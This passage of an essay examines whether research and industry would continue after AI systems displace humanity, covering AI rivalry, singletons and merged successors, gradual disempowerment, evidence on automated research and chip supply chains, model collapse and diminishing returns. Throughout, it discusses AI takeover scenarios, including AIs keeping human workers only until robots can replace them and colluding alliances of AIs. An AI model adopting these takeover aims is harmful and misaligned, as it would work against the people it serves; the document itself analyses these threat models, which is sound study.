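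In the same example, other influences could easily outweigh selection. If each research AI cut its spending from 10% to 9.9% during the first year, the average would fall by about 0.05 percentage points, twice as much as selection raised it. Selection would dominate only if research gave a large advantage or the AIs rarely changed their habits. Hendrycks expects AI generations to be very short, possibly minutes long, which could make selection much faster than it is here. But factories and mines take time to build, so the AIs' resources might not multiply as fast as their software.

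The economist Robin Hanson (2008) thinks our descendants' behavior will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Without strong coordination, selection would determine which strategies became common. He had earlier applied this idea to space colonists in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), where he argued that selection may eventually determine how those at the frontier behave.

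But selection does not always favour research. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, says selection favours anything that tends to cause similar things in the future. An AI can do this by making new systems like itself, lasting a long time, or changing existing systems to resemble it. An AI that never invented anything could therefore win by being very hard to destroy, or by getting its rivals' machines to run its program.

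An AI could also copy its rivals' discoveries. If one AI spends a tenth of its resources on finding a better alloy and a rival steals the formula a week later, the first AI gains only a week's advantage. Human societies reduce this problem with patents and public funding, but rival AIs might have no court to enforce patents and no government to fund research. Research would then be worthwhile only if an AI could keep its results secret or use them before anyone caught up. But secrecy would waste effort, since ten AIs might each spend a century discovering the same alloy.

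Very intense competition can prevent useful inventions. *Studies On Slack* uses the example of an eye that evolves in several parts, the first of which is useless without the others. An animal with only the first part is slightly less fit than its eyeless relatives, so under perfect competition its line always dies out before the other parts evolve. Weaker competition would give the line a chance to survive long enough to evolve them.

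Long research projects could also put an AI at a disadvantage against its rivals. If an AI's growth fell from 2% to 1% a year for a century while it worked on a new kind of reactor, it would end up with about 37% of the resources it would otherwise have had. A rival might destroy it before the reactor worked. The AIs most likely to survive would be those that did quick, useful research and skipped basic science.

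Bostrom raised a related worry in his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*. If beings that devote everything to survival and reproduction outcompete the rest, the activities people enjoy for their own sake could disappear, even as civilization became more complex and capable. Curiosity with no practical use would be at risk, along with music and humour. Bostrom thought that only a singleton could reliably prevent this. A singleton would also be the arrangement most able to stop research altogether, but it might be the best able to protect research with no practical use.

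### How the rivalry could end

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He cites the rise of agriculture as a major change that competitive pressure produced without anyone choosing it. He thinks that a world government, strong coordination among many parties or a strong advantage for defenders could each stop such pressure in principle. The same conditions could free AIs from having to do research to keep up with rivals.

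The third requires no agreement. If an AI could build defences that no attacker had the resources to break, it could ignore its neighbours' inventions. But it would keep researching defences unless it was confident that nobody would ever invent a way through them.

Rivals could also agree to stop a particular kind of research. If the paperclip AI and the staple AI each devote 30% of their resources to weapons that cancel each other out, both would gain by stopping, provided that each could check that the other had stopped. Bostrom suggests that agents able to change their own goals might make honouring past commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. AIs could use this method to ban weapons research, or even to agree not to improve themselves. They might still continue other research, such as improving furnaces, because a weapons ban would not remove their reasons for doing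 it.

The AIs could go further and merge. Suppose the planet holds 100 units of resources and a war would destroy half of them. If the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, it can expect 30 units from the war, and the staple AI can expect 20. If they instead built a single successor that used 60 units for paperclips and 40 for staples, each would get twice what it could expect from war. They might still fight if they disagreed about who would win or couldn't verify the successor's goals.

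*The Future of Darwinism* discusses whether political centralization will continue until there is a world government, and quotes Bostrom's view that "it is more likely true than not" that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Hendrycks expects many AIs to spread and improve gradually, which he thinks is more likely than a single system suddenly becoming good at everything. Both predictions could be right, since many AIs might coexist for a century and then merge. The merged AI would inherit the technology their competition had produced, but it could decide that no more was needed.

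Hendrycks also discusses an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs that cooperate to stop any one of them from exploiting the others. He proposes it as a way to protect people, but warns that power might become concentrated and the members might collude. After a takeover, a similar alliance could keep the peace while letting its members compete in other ways. Its effect on research would depend on which kinds of competition it allowed. If members could gain resources from one another by offering better factories but not by force, competition would still reward invention.

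*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) offers a more hopeful view of competition, with models of how cooperation and fairness evolve under diminishing returns. Diminishing returns could make conflict less attractive, since an AI with a million mines would gain little from one more. The argument is weaker for an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, because the millionth mine yields as many paperclips as the first, so it is equally worth fighting over.

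If the AIs neither agree nor merge, they might fight until few resources remain for research. Hendrycks notes that arms races in nature waste resources and often leave species no better off than their ancestors. He also imagines leaders who think that giving AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% risk of losing control of them, but that they will certainly be defeated if they refuse and the enemy goes ahead. Such leaders might rationally accept the risk. Rival AIs could face similar choices about weapons that might destroy everyone and so end research.

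Even a less destructive conflict could reduce research. If seizing a factory takes fewer resources than inventing a better one, AIs will prefer to seize factories, and most of their research will be on how to do so. An AI that leads in chemistry might then lose to one with more missiles. Rivalry therefore promotes research most reliably when AIs can gain resources more easily by inventing than by stealing, and when defeat is common enough to matter but rare enough that they can plan ahead.

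### If nobody seizes control

Both scenarios so far involve AIs that knowingly pursue their own plans. But people might also lose control gradually, without any AI planning a takeover, while companies, courts and ministries operate much as before. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. As AI replaces people in these roles, the institutions have less reason to do what people want.

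In 2023, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a scenario with many competing AIs that they called the production web. Companies first use AI to advise their managers. Those that let it make more decisions do better, so their competitors follow, until largely automated companies trade mainly with one another. People can no longer stop the system, because any company that slows down loses business to the others. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive but machines do not.

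Research could continue in a production web because the arrangements that pay for it are already in place. A chip company would fund a laboratory because its competitors did, and a ministry would pay out grants because the law required it. The AIs would not need to value discovery for its own sake, or even have a view on whether civilization should keep inventing things. Hendrycks notes that departments within companies and governments tend to preserve themselves and make the rest of the organization depend on them. An automated research department might do the same, and keep its funding long after anyone had last reviewed its purpose.

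But research can stay funded without producing any knowledge. If a grant agency paid for each published result, AI researchers could write papers and AI reviewers could approve them for a thousand years without producing a new technique. People sometimes notice such failures today when a drug doesn't work or a bridge falls down. In an automated economy, a company would still notice if its new alloy broke, because it would lose customers to companies with better alloys. A grant agency with a guaranteed income might never find out that its papers contained nothing new. Research funded by competing companies is therefore more likely to keep producing knowledge than research that continues only because a rule requires it.

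Research topics would also change as people lost influence. Medical companies do research because patients, insurers and governments pay for treatments, so most of that work would end if the payments stopped. But a foundation with its own money and a charter to cure malaria might keep testing vaccines after the last person who could catch the disease had died. Its managers would have to consider the charter's purpose, not just its wording, to know that they should stop.

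Research might also persist because AIs inherit a culture that values it. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson argues that people are now giving AIs tendencies to value art, law, democracy and inquiry, among other things, and that AIs will tend to pass these on to the AIs they help build. If he is right, AIs might do research for its own sake, without calculating whether it would be useful. But under strong competition, AIs that valued inquiry with no practical use would be outcompeted by those that didn't, as in Bostrom's account of evolution.

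*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) predicts that continued automation will produce an ecosystem of competing AIs that could be difficult to control in the long run. If so, a gradual takeover would also lead to rivalry between AIs, but these competitors would start with human laws, contracts and markets, which already reward invention and restrict theft to some extent. It is much less certain that they would keep obeying those laws once nobody enforced them on people's behalf.

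### Whether monopoly leads to stagnation

If rivalry keeps research going, research might decline without it, even if a singleton never decided to stop. *Will World Government Rot?*, another post on Hanson's blog, raises this possibility for human institutions. It notes that large software systems grow harder to change until somebody replaces them, that older firms grow more slowly, that innovation falls sharply in industries with very few firms, and that empires rise and fall. It contrasts these with biospheres and industries with many competitors, which keep producing new things. The post leaves open which group a world government would belong to.

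Some of this evidence is less one-sided than it looks, because two of the studies the post cites on innovation and competition concern an "inverted U", the hypothesis that innovation is greatest at moderate competition and lower at both extremes. The hypothesis would fit both the example of the eye and the decline of monopolies.

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is a popular example of a government that had no serious internal rival and let a technology stagnate. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main rivals in 1600, and the last major war against the family's opponents ended in 1615. The shoguns tightly controlled gunmaking. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin presented this as a society's deliberate return to the sword. The case seems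 to fit two of Bostrom's points, since better guns could have helped rebels and there was no longer an arms race to win.

Later historians have shown that Japan did not really give up guns. David Howell's 2009 article *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* describes how common they were in the countryside, where farmers used them against animals that damaged crops. Guns stayed in use but changed little, which is closer to maintaining a technology than to abandoning it. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese guns were far behind Western ones.

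The Tokugawa example illustrates how peace can slow weapons research, but not general stagnation. Japanese scholars made original discoveries in mathematics during the same period, and physicians translated Dutch works on anatomy. The shoguns also ruled only one country while others kept improving their guns, and foreign pressure eventually forced Japan to catch up. A global singleton might face no such outside pressure.

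The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that Europe's division into many states helped new ideas survive. A thinker in trouble with one ruler could often move to another country or publish there, and rulers competed for talented people. Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe benefited because no later empire dominated it as Rome had. Without such an empire, no single ruler could stop a line of inquiry across the whole continent.

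Historians have raised objections to this kind of explanation. Europe was divided for about a thousand years before the Industrial Revolution, so division alone can't explain it. India was also divided for much of its history but did not industrialize first. China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) produced movable type and major advances in gunpowder weapons while one government ruled most of the Chinese population, though the Song also faced powerful rivals to the north. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence*, gave much more weight to conveniently located coal and to the resources Europe obtained from the Americas. Division also led to frequent wars, which killed scholars and destroyed workshops.

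Mokyr himself does not think political division was enough. Scholars in different countries also exchanged findings and criticized one another's work through a shared intellectual community called the Republic of Letters. An inventor in a small state could therefore draw on the knowledge of a whole continent. Rival AIs that kept all their discoveries secret would be divided as Europe was but would not exchange ideas, so they might not repeat its success even if Mokyr is right.

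### How far the comparison applies to software

A singleton would lack many of the weaknesses of human monopolies. It need not have corrupt officials, heirs who quarrel over the throne or advisers who are afraid to report bad news. It might also be much better at planning. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* notes that one defence of free markets is that nothing else can solve the planning problems of a large economy, but that better computers, algorithms and data keep making larger problems solvable. The failure of a government that couldn't calculate what its factories needed would therefore be weak evidence about how a superintelligence would do.

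*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* also gives a reason competition might still be useful. Many systems have a fast learning process inside a slower one that checks the results against reality. For example, managers plan a company's work, and bankruptcy removes the company if the plans are bad enough. A singleton has no rival to bankrupt it, so it could make the same mistake everywhere for a very long time.

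A single AI in control could try to replace the pressure of outside rivals by holding contests among its parts. A paperclip AI might have a thousand groups of its copies design different furnaces, then build the ten best and give the winners more computing power. This would probably reproduce much of the benefit of a competitive industry with less waste. But because the AI would set the rules and could cancel the contest at any time, the contest couldn't force it to do research the way an outside rival could.

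The evidence about decaying software applies to AIs more directly than the evidence about empires. *Will World Government Rot?* explains that as programmers change software to meet new needs, they connect parts that were once separate. This makes later changes harder, until it is usually easier to start from scratch. A superintelligence might write tidier programs than people, but if it couldn't, it would eventually have to choose between keeping a program it could hardly change and writing a new one that might alter its goals.

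Hendrycks gives an example of competition solving this problem. Microsoft's monopoly helped Internet Explorer dominate web browsing, but the browser became known as slow and unsafe, and people stopped using it. Microsoft moved to a new browser based on the same technology as Google's Chrome. This could happen only because there were other browsers for users to switch to and for Microsoft to copy.

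A singleton that could judge its own performance accurately might replace its bad software even without competitors. *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Hanson's blog, considers a government that might avoid collapse by holding itself to measurable long-term goals. The post concludes that a competent government with bad values is more worrying than one that decays. Such a government might maintain its laboratories well and still forbid whole areas of research.

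The number of AIs in control also doesn't reliably predict how varied their ideas would be. Hendrycks argues that varied groups of AIs make better decisions and adapt better to change, and he expects competition to produce that variety. But a thousand rivals copied from the same model might have the same blind spots and try the same experiments. A singleton could explore more ideas than those rivals if it trained researchers that differed from one another.

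## Whether machines could run research and industry without people

An AI with every reason to do research would still need three abilities to do it without people: solving problems that somebody has already stated, choosing questions and judging the answers, and maintaining the necessary power stations, mines, chip factories, robots and laboratories. If people had been handling an essential step, that step would stop when they disappeared, and the rest might stop soon afterwards. AI systems have advanced very quickly at solving stated problems, but their judgment is much less reliable, and they are a long way from running an industrial economy.

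### Solving stated problems

Mathematics is a good test of problem-solving because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check some of the answers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. If each family answers one problem, the model made progress on about one in eleven, which is a high rate for research problems. A machine can also attempt thousands of them at once.

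OpenAI reported these figures itself, and also said that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results.

About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The others are less certain. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within 24 hours because a sign error had invalidated a central argument and two further manuscripts relied on the same construction. OpenAI revised another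 fourteen, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland still expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable.

A proof can pass a computer's check and still not match its written explanation. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code, the version a computer can check, does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A civilization that recorded the two as one proof would have a correct theorem with the wrong explanation, which would be a poor basis for further work.

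On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. It released a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about rotating a thin needle in as little space as possible, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. It withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, until a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Machines now write proofs faster than people can read them. Having machines check one another's work would remove that delay, but they might share the same mistakes.

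Outside mathematics, AI systems have become good at the more modest task of reproducing published results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses a test in which a system must reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and within fifteen months they scored about as high as the test could measure.

### Choosing questions and judging answers

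It is unclear whether people came up with all 4,000 problems. Some of the questions in OpenAI's manuscripts were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at the company had thought of them and suggested that the model had. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can already invent questions, though not necessarily good ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant.

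Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested judgment more directly. They took the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, gave each question to an AI agent, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data going into a certain kind of model no longer resembles what the model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors for experiments. They could search the web, but the answers were not yet published.

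The graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, so engineering was not the problem. People stepped in to patch a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

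The agents failed because they gave up too easily on their better ideas. Both started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An automated reviewer rejected every draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the study. Both finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. One grader, Viet Nguyen, complained that an agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal would work.

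Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had also answered the same questions in their own way, which could have biased them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures, so the result does not depend on one model. Newer models have come out since, and the team plans to test some of them.

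The automated reviews suggest one way that judgment might improve. They identified many of the faults that the human graders cared about most, though these were mixed in with trivial ones. If AI systems can recognize bad research more reliably than they can produce good research, developers could use the reviews to train AI systems to do better research. But Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewer was discerning or just harsh, because it rejected everything it reviewed, all of which deserved rejection.

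AI companies report faster progress, based on internal records that outsiders can't check. OpenAI claims in *Research acceleration* (2026) to have a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

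Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports a similar measure from Anthropic. In August 2026, the company's Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. A model leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at the top of the scale would also identify the problem and put its solution into use without human involvement. Anthropic says Claude has not reached that level in any of the work it measured.

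There are some signs that judgment is improving too. Reporting on Anthropic's internal results, gentic.news says that the best model's choice of the next step in a research session beat the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But picking the next step is a much smaller decision than picking a field or abandoning a project, which the same account still lists as human strengths. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, cautions that the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

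An AI capable of displacing humanity would presumably have better judgment than the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. But the skills needed for a takeover, such as hacking, persuasion and planning, are different from knowing which experiments will matter in twenty years. After a takeover, the AI could learn to judge that only from its own results.

### Whether automated research would feed on itself

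If AI systems improve the algorithms that make AI systems better, research might speed itself up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when this would continue without any additional people or chips. They measure each influence by its elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In their basic model, progress keeps accelerating if:

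**a + b × c > 1**

Here *a* is the effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new improvements, *b* is the effect of AI capabilities on that rate, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities. If *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8, then *a* + *bc* is 0.8, so growth gradually slows. If AI systems became more useful to researchers and *b* rose to 0.9, the total would be 1.12 and growth would accelerate.

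Cunningham and colleagues define the threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI models' capabilities. Each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents arrived, although the figure seems to be increasing. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

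Below the threshold, research would still make progress, but there would be no intelligence explosion. With a total of 0.5 and constant inputs, algorithmic efficiency in this model eventually grows with the square of time. An AI civilization's algorithms would then be about 100 times as efficient after a thousand years as after a century, even though the growth rate of efficiency would have fallen steadily.

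The condition assumes that human labour stays constant, and this assumption matters more here than the condition itself, because a takeover that killed everyone would reduce human labour to zero. If even one essential research task can't be done without people, research would then stop, however large the total is. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of "taste" as a possible reason for such a bottleneck, and the rejected papers suggest that this is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues also discuss shortages of computing power and good data, both of which depend partly on the physical economy.

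### Keeping up the physical base

To run without people, an AI would need to make its own chips, at least to replace the ones that wear out. Production starts in furnaces that turn quartz and carbon into raw silicon, which chemical plants then purify. Another furnace melts the silicon in a crucible of extremely pure quartz, much of which is mined around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Machines draw a single crystal out of the melt, saw it into wafers and polish them. A chip factory then puts each wafer through hundreds of steps over about three months.

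For the finest patterns, the factory needs a machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The machine fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin every second and uses the resulting light to print circuits. It contains more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors that Zeiss makes in Germany. Other suppliers provide the gases, the light-sensitive chemicals and the memory chips that go next to the processor. When Hurricane Helene shut down the Spruce Pine mines in 2024, chip makers had stocks, and people got the mines running again fairly soon. Without people, robots would have to do that recovery work, including clearing the roads.

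The chain is also circular. The mine's excavators contain chips, the chip factory needs a power station, and the power station needs transformers, whose makers need copper, steel and power. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a 1980 NASA study, used "closure" to mean how much of itself a self-copying factory on the Moon could make. An industrial system with 99% closure could grow for a long time on stored parts, but it would eventually fail if the missing 1% was chips.

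Robots already do some of this work. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, has long had robots that build other robots and can run for weeks without supervision. In 2025, the company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory over about eleven months, and that their forearms had been the most common point of hardware failure. Industry relies on a lot of irregular work, such as repairing those forearms. In 2024, the world's factories had fewer than five million industrial robots, compared with more than three billion human workers across the whole economy.

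Automated laboratories also still need people. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in early 2026 that GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells and cut production costs by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the supplies. In an earlier system, the A-Lab in Berkeley, the robots mixed and heated powders competently, but the software misread some of the results. Its developers announced in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, but a group led by Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the data and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials.

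An AI that understood that it depended on human workers would have a strong reason to keep them working until it could replace them. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to expand industry first by directing human workers and only later through fully autonomous robot factories. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues from the same year, AIs kill nearly everyone only after building a large robot economy. That order of events makes sense, although the scenario is a story and not evidence. If people die before such an economy exists, for example in a war or through an AI's mistake, progress is more likely to end because the machines can't sustain it.

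Even then, an AI civilization might not end at once. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, faulty processors or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If each interruption had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of those chips a year. At that rate, an AI that needed only 1% of the world's existing AI chips could keep going for almost 50 years. Electricity is much more urgent, since most grids would fail within days or weeks without staff and fuel. An AI would also need capable repair robots to begin rebuilding industry. If it had them, along with a few solar farms and batteries, it might have decades to rebuild a simpler industry, perhaps starting with older chips that are easier to make.

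### How an automated economy could grow without inventing anything

Suppose the machines do manage to run everything. Growiec and Prettner use a model of the economy that separates hardware, which does physical work, from software, which supplies the information that directs it. Each is of limited use without the other, much as a truck and a driver are. As long as human thinking is essential, their equation for output is approximately:

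**Y = F(αK, γAhN)**

Y is output, K is the stock of machines and computers, A is the level of technology, h is the average person's skill, N is the number of people, and α and γ are constants. If technology and population stay the same, each additional machine adds less output than the last, because there is not enough human thinking to direct them all. In the long run, only technology that makes human thinking more productive can keep output growing.

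If computers can do all the thinking and no people remain, the equation becomes:

**Y = αK × F(1, Aψχ/α)**

The new symbols are ψ, the efficiency of the algorithms, and χ, the amount of computing per unit of machinery. If technology does not advance, everything after the multiplication sign is constant, so twice as many machines produce exactly twice as much. Machines can build more machines indefinitely, and a growing number of computers supplies the extra thinking.

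Suppose 100 units of machinery produce 30 units of output a year, half of the output goes into new machinery, and 5% of the machinery wears out annually. In the version with people, they can direct only the original 100 units. There are no new inventions in either version.

| Years | Machines, if human thinking is essential | Output | Machines, if thinking is automated | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
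| 0 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 180 | 30 | 259 | 78 |
| 50 | 285 | 30 | 11,739 | 3,522 |

The automated economy grows by 10% a year through expansion alone. Growiec and Prettner expect real growth to approach the rate at which computing hardware accumulates. That rate has historically been 20–30% a year, about ten times the growth rate of the world economy. They assume that energy and other hardware will not limit growth, but accept that physical constraints could make this too optimistic. They also argue that high-level decisions are a bottleneck like any other human task, so growth this fast would require AI to take over management and government as well.

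This model weakens a common reason for expecting research to continue. In a human economy, centuries of growth are good evidence of invention, but an automated economy could grow just as much by filling a planet with copies of the same factory. Research would still greatly increase output. If the AI in the example found a technique at the start that raised output per machine by 10%, the gain would compound, and after 50 years its output would be more than twice as large as it would have been without the technique. A patient AI would therefore have reason to do research early, even though it could grow without it.

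### Whether machine-only science would decay or narrow

AI systems have learned a great deal from human writing. Without people, they would increasingly learn from one another's output, and some researchers worry that this would gradually ruin them. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

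Rare information disappears first when models learn from the output of earlier models. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of 10,000, and each new model learns from 10,000 documents that the last one wrote. There is a 37% chance that the fact appears in none of them, and if that happens, later models can't recover it. Common facts survive much longer, so the models' picture of the world becomes simpler and more uniform before it becomes absurd.

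This experiment was a harsh test because each generation's text mostly replaced what came before. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added each generation's text to it. They proved that, in a simple statistical model, error grows without limit if each generation replaces the data, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial level if the data accumulate. They saw the same pattern in experiments with language models. An AI civilization could easily keep the human archive, using the same error correction that would protect its stored goals.

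Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues were less reassuring in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), finding that even a small fixed share of unchecked synthetic data can prevent a model from improving as its training set grows. But in a related paper, *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues showed that discarding bad outputs can prevent this problem, even if the checker makes mistakes.

Science has checks of this kind. The proof checker Lean can reject an invalid proof, and a furnace test can show that an alloy melts at the wrong temperature. Experiments also add information that did not come from an earlier model, so losing laboratories could do more harm than losing human authors. Collapse is a serious danger for a civilization that only reads and writes papers, but a much smaller one if it keeps building instruments and trusts their measurements over its own texts.

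The narrowing of research seems harder to prevent. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered an almost 5% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

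The study concerns human scientists using AI as a tool, and successful scientists may have been quicker to adopt it. Some of the pressure towards popular subjects also comes from careers and funding, which an AI civilization might not have. But less-studied subjects would still lack data. A machine will usually make faster progress on proteins, with a million known structures, than on a phenomenon seen only twice, so a system that rewards quick results will keep favoring subjects with plenty of data.

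An AI could counteract this by reserving part of its laboratories for neglected subjects, or by rewarding measurements where it has little data. It would have to continue through many failures, since most neglected subjects are probably not worth studying. By contrast, the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours.

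## Diminishing returns, physical limits and expansion after discovery ends

Even if an AI could run its own laboratories, its discoveries would still need to be worth the resources they took. How long research remained worthwhile would depend on how much useful knowledge was left and how quickly it became harder to find. The only available record of research comes from one species, humans, and covers a few centuries.

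### What the human record shows

The best-known measurement comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They took a technology that had improved at a measurable rate and divided that rate by the number of people working on it:

**Research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers**

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, so equipment counts as well as people. The number of components that fit on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen. The paper estimates that research productivity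 fell about 41-fold over that time, halving roughly every 13 years. It also finds declining research productivity in medicine and in efforts to raise crop yields. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up study using the same method found the same pattern outside the United States.

The formula behind the 41-fold fall measures percentage growth, and each percent is worth more in a larger economy. Research can therefore remain worthwhile even as each researcher achieves less in percentage terms, so the fall does not necessarily mean that invention is nearly over.

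Economists often model this with an equation for the rate at which new ideas appear:

**New ideas per year = Z × A^φ**

Z is research effort and A is the stock of ideas. If φ is positive, past discoveries make new ones easier. If φ is negative, new discoveries get harder because people have already found the easy ones, which economists call "fishing out". Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the US economy imply that φ is about −2. With steady effort, the level of technology would then grow roughly as the cube root of all the research ever done. Doubling it would take eight times as much total research, and doubling it again would take 64 times the original total, so progress would slow enormously but never stop.

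Several economists have questioned how much of the decline is permanent. The share of the US workforce in research has tripled since the 1960s, and Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the newcomers were less able on average. Part of their evidence is that people who leave research earn less beforehand than those who stay, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than other researchers. They estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Correcting for this makes the predicted long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high. An AI could avoid this problem by copying its best researcher, since every copy would be equally able.

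Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) find that the scarce input to research is capital, such as laboratories and instruments. Each researcher has become about 1% more productive per year at generating patent applications, but extra researchers can't easily make up for missing equipment. On this view, a lack of instruments would soon limit the progress of an AI that ran a billion copies of a physicist but built no new telescopes.

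*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) presents a third challenge. It tracked patenting by US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input rose, while the growth that firms achieved apart from their patents fell. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, says that if Bloom and colleagues are right, a vast supply of artificial researchers is what growth needs, but if the constraint is something else, more researchers may not help much. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, though, because a firm can split one invention into several patents or patent something trivial.

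Clancy's review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable consensus about the data. His *Science is getting harder* collects evidence that discoveries in basic science are getting smaller on average. A forum post, *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, adds that people have also become better at finding ideas, and that over the long run this has generally outpaced the growing difficulty.

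This evidence doesn't show where progress in a field will end. Bloom and colleagues estimated that chips had some of the mildest diminishing returns of anything they studied, because a modest rise in effort kept producing enormous gains. Yet some layers in a modern chip are only a few atoms thick, and no layer can be thinner than one atom. Nobody could have predicted that limit from fifty years of data on research productivity.

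### Where physics sets a ceiling

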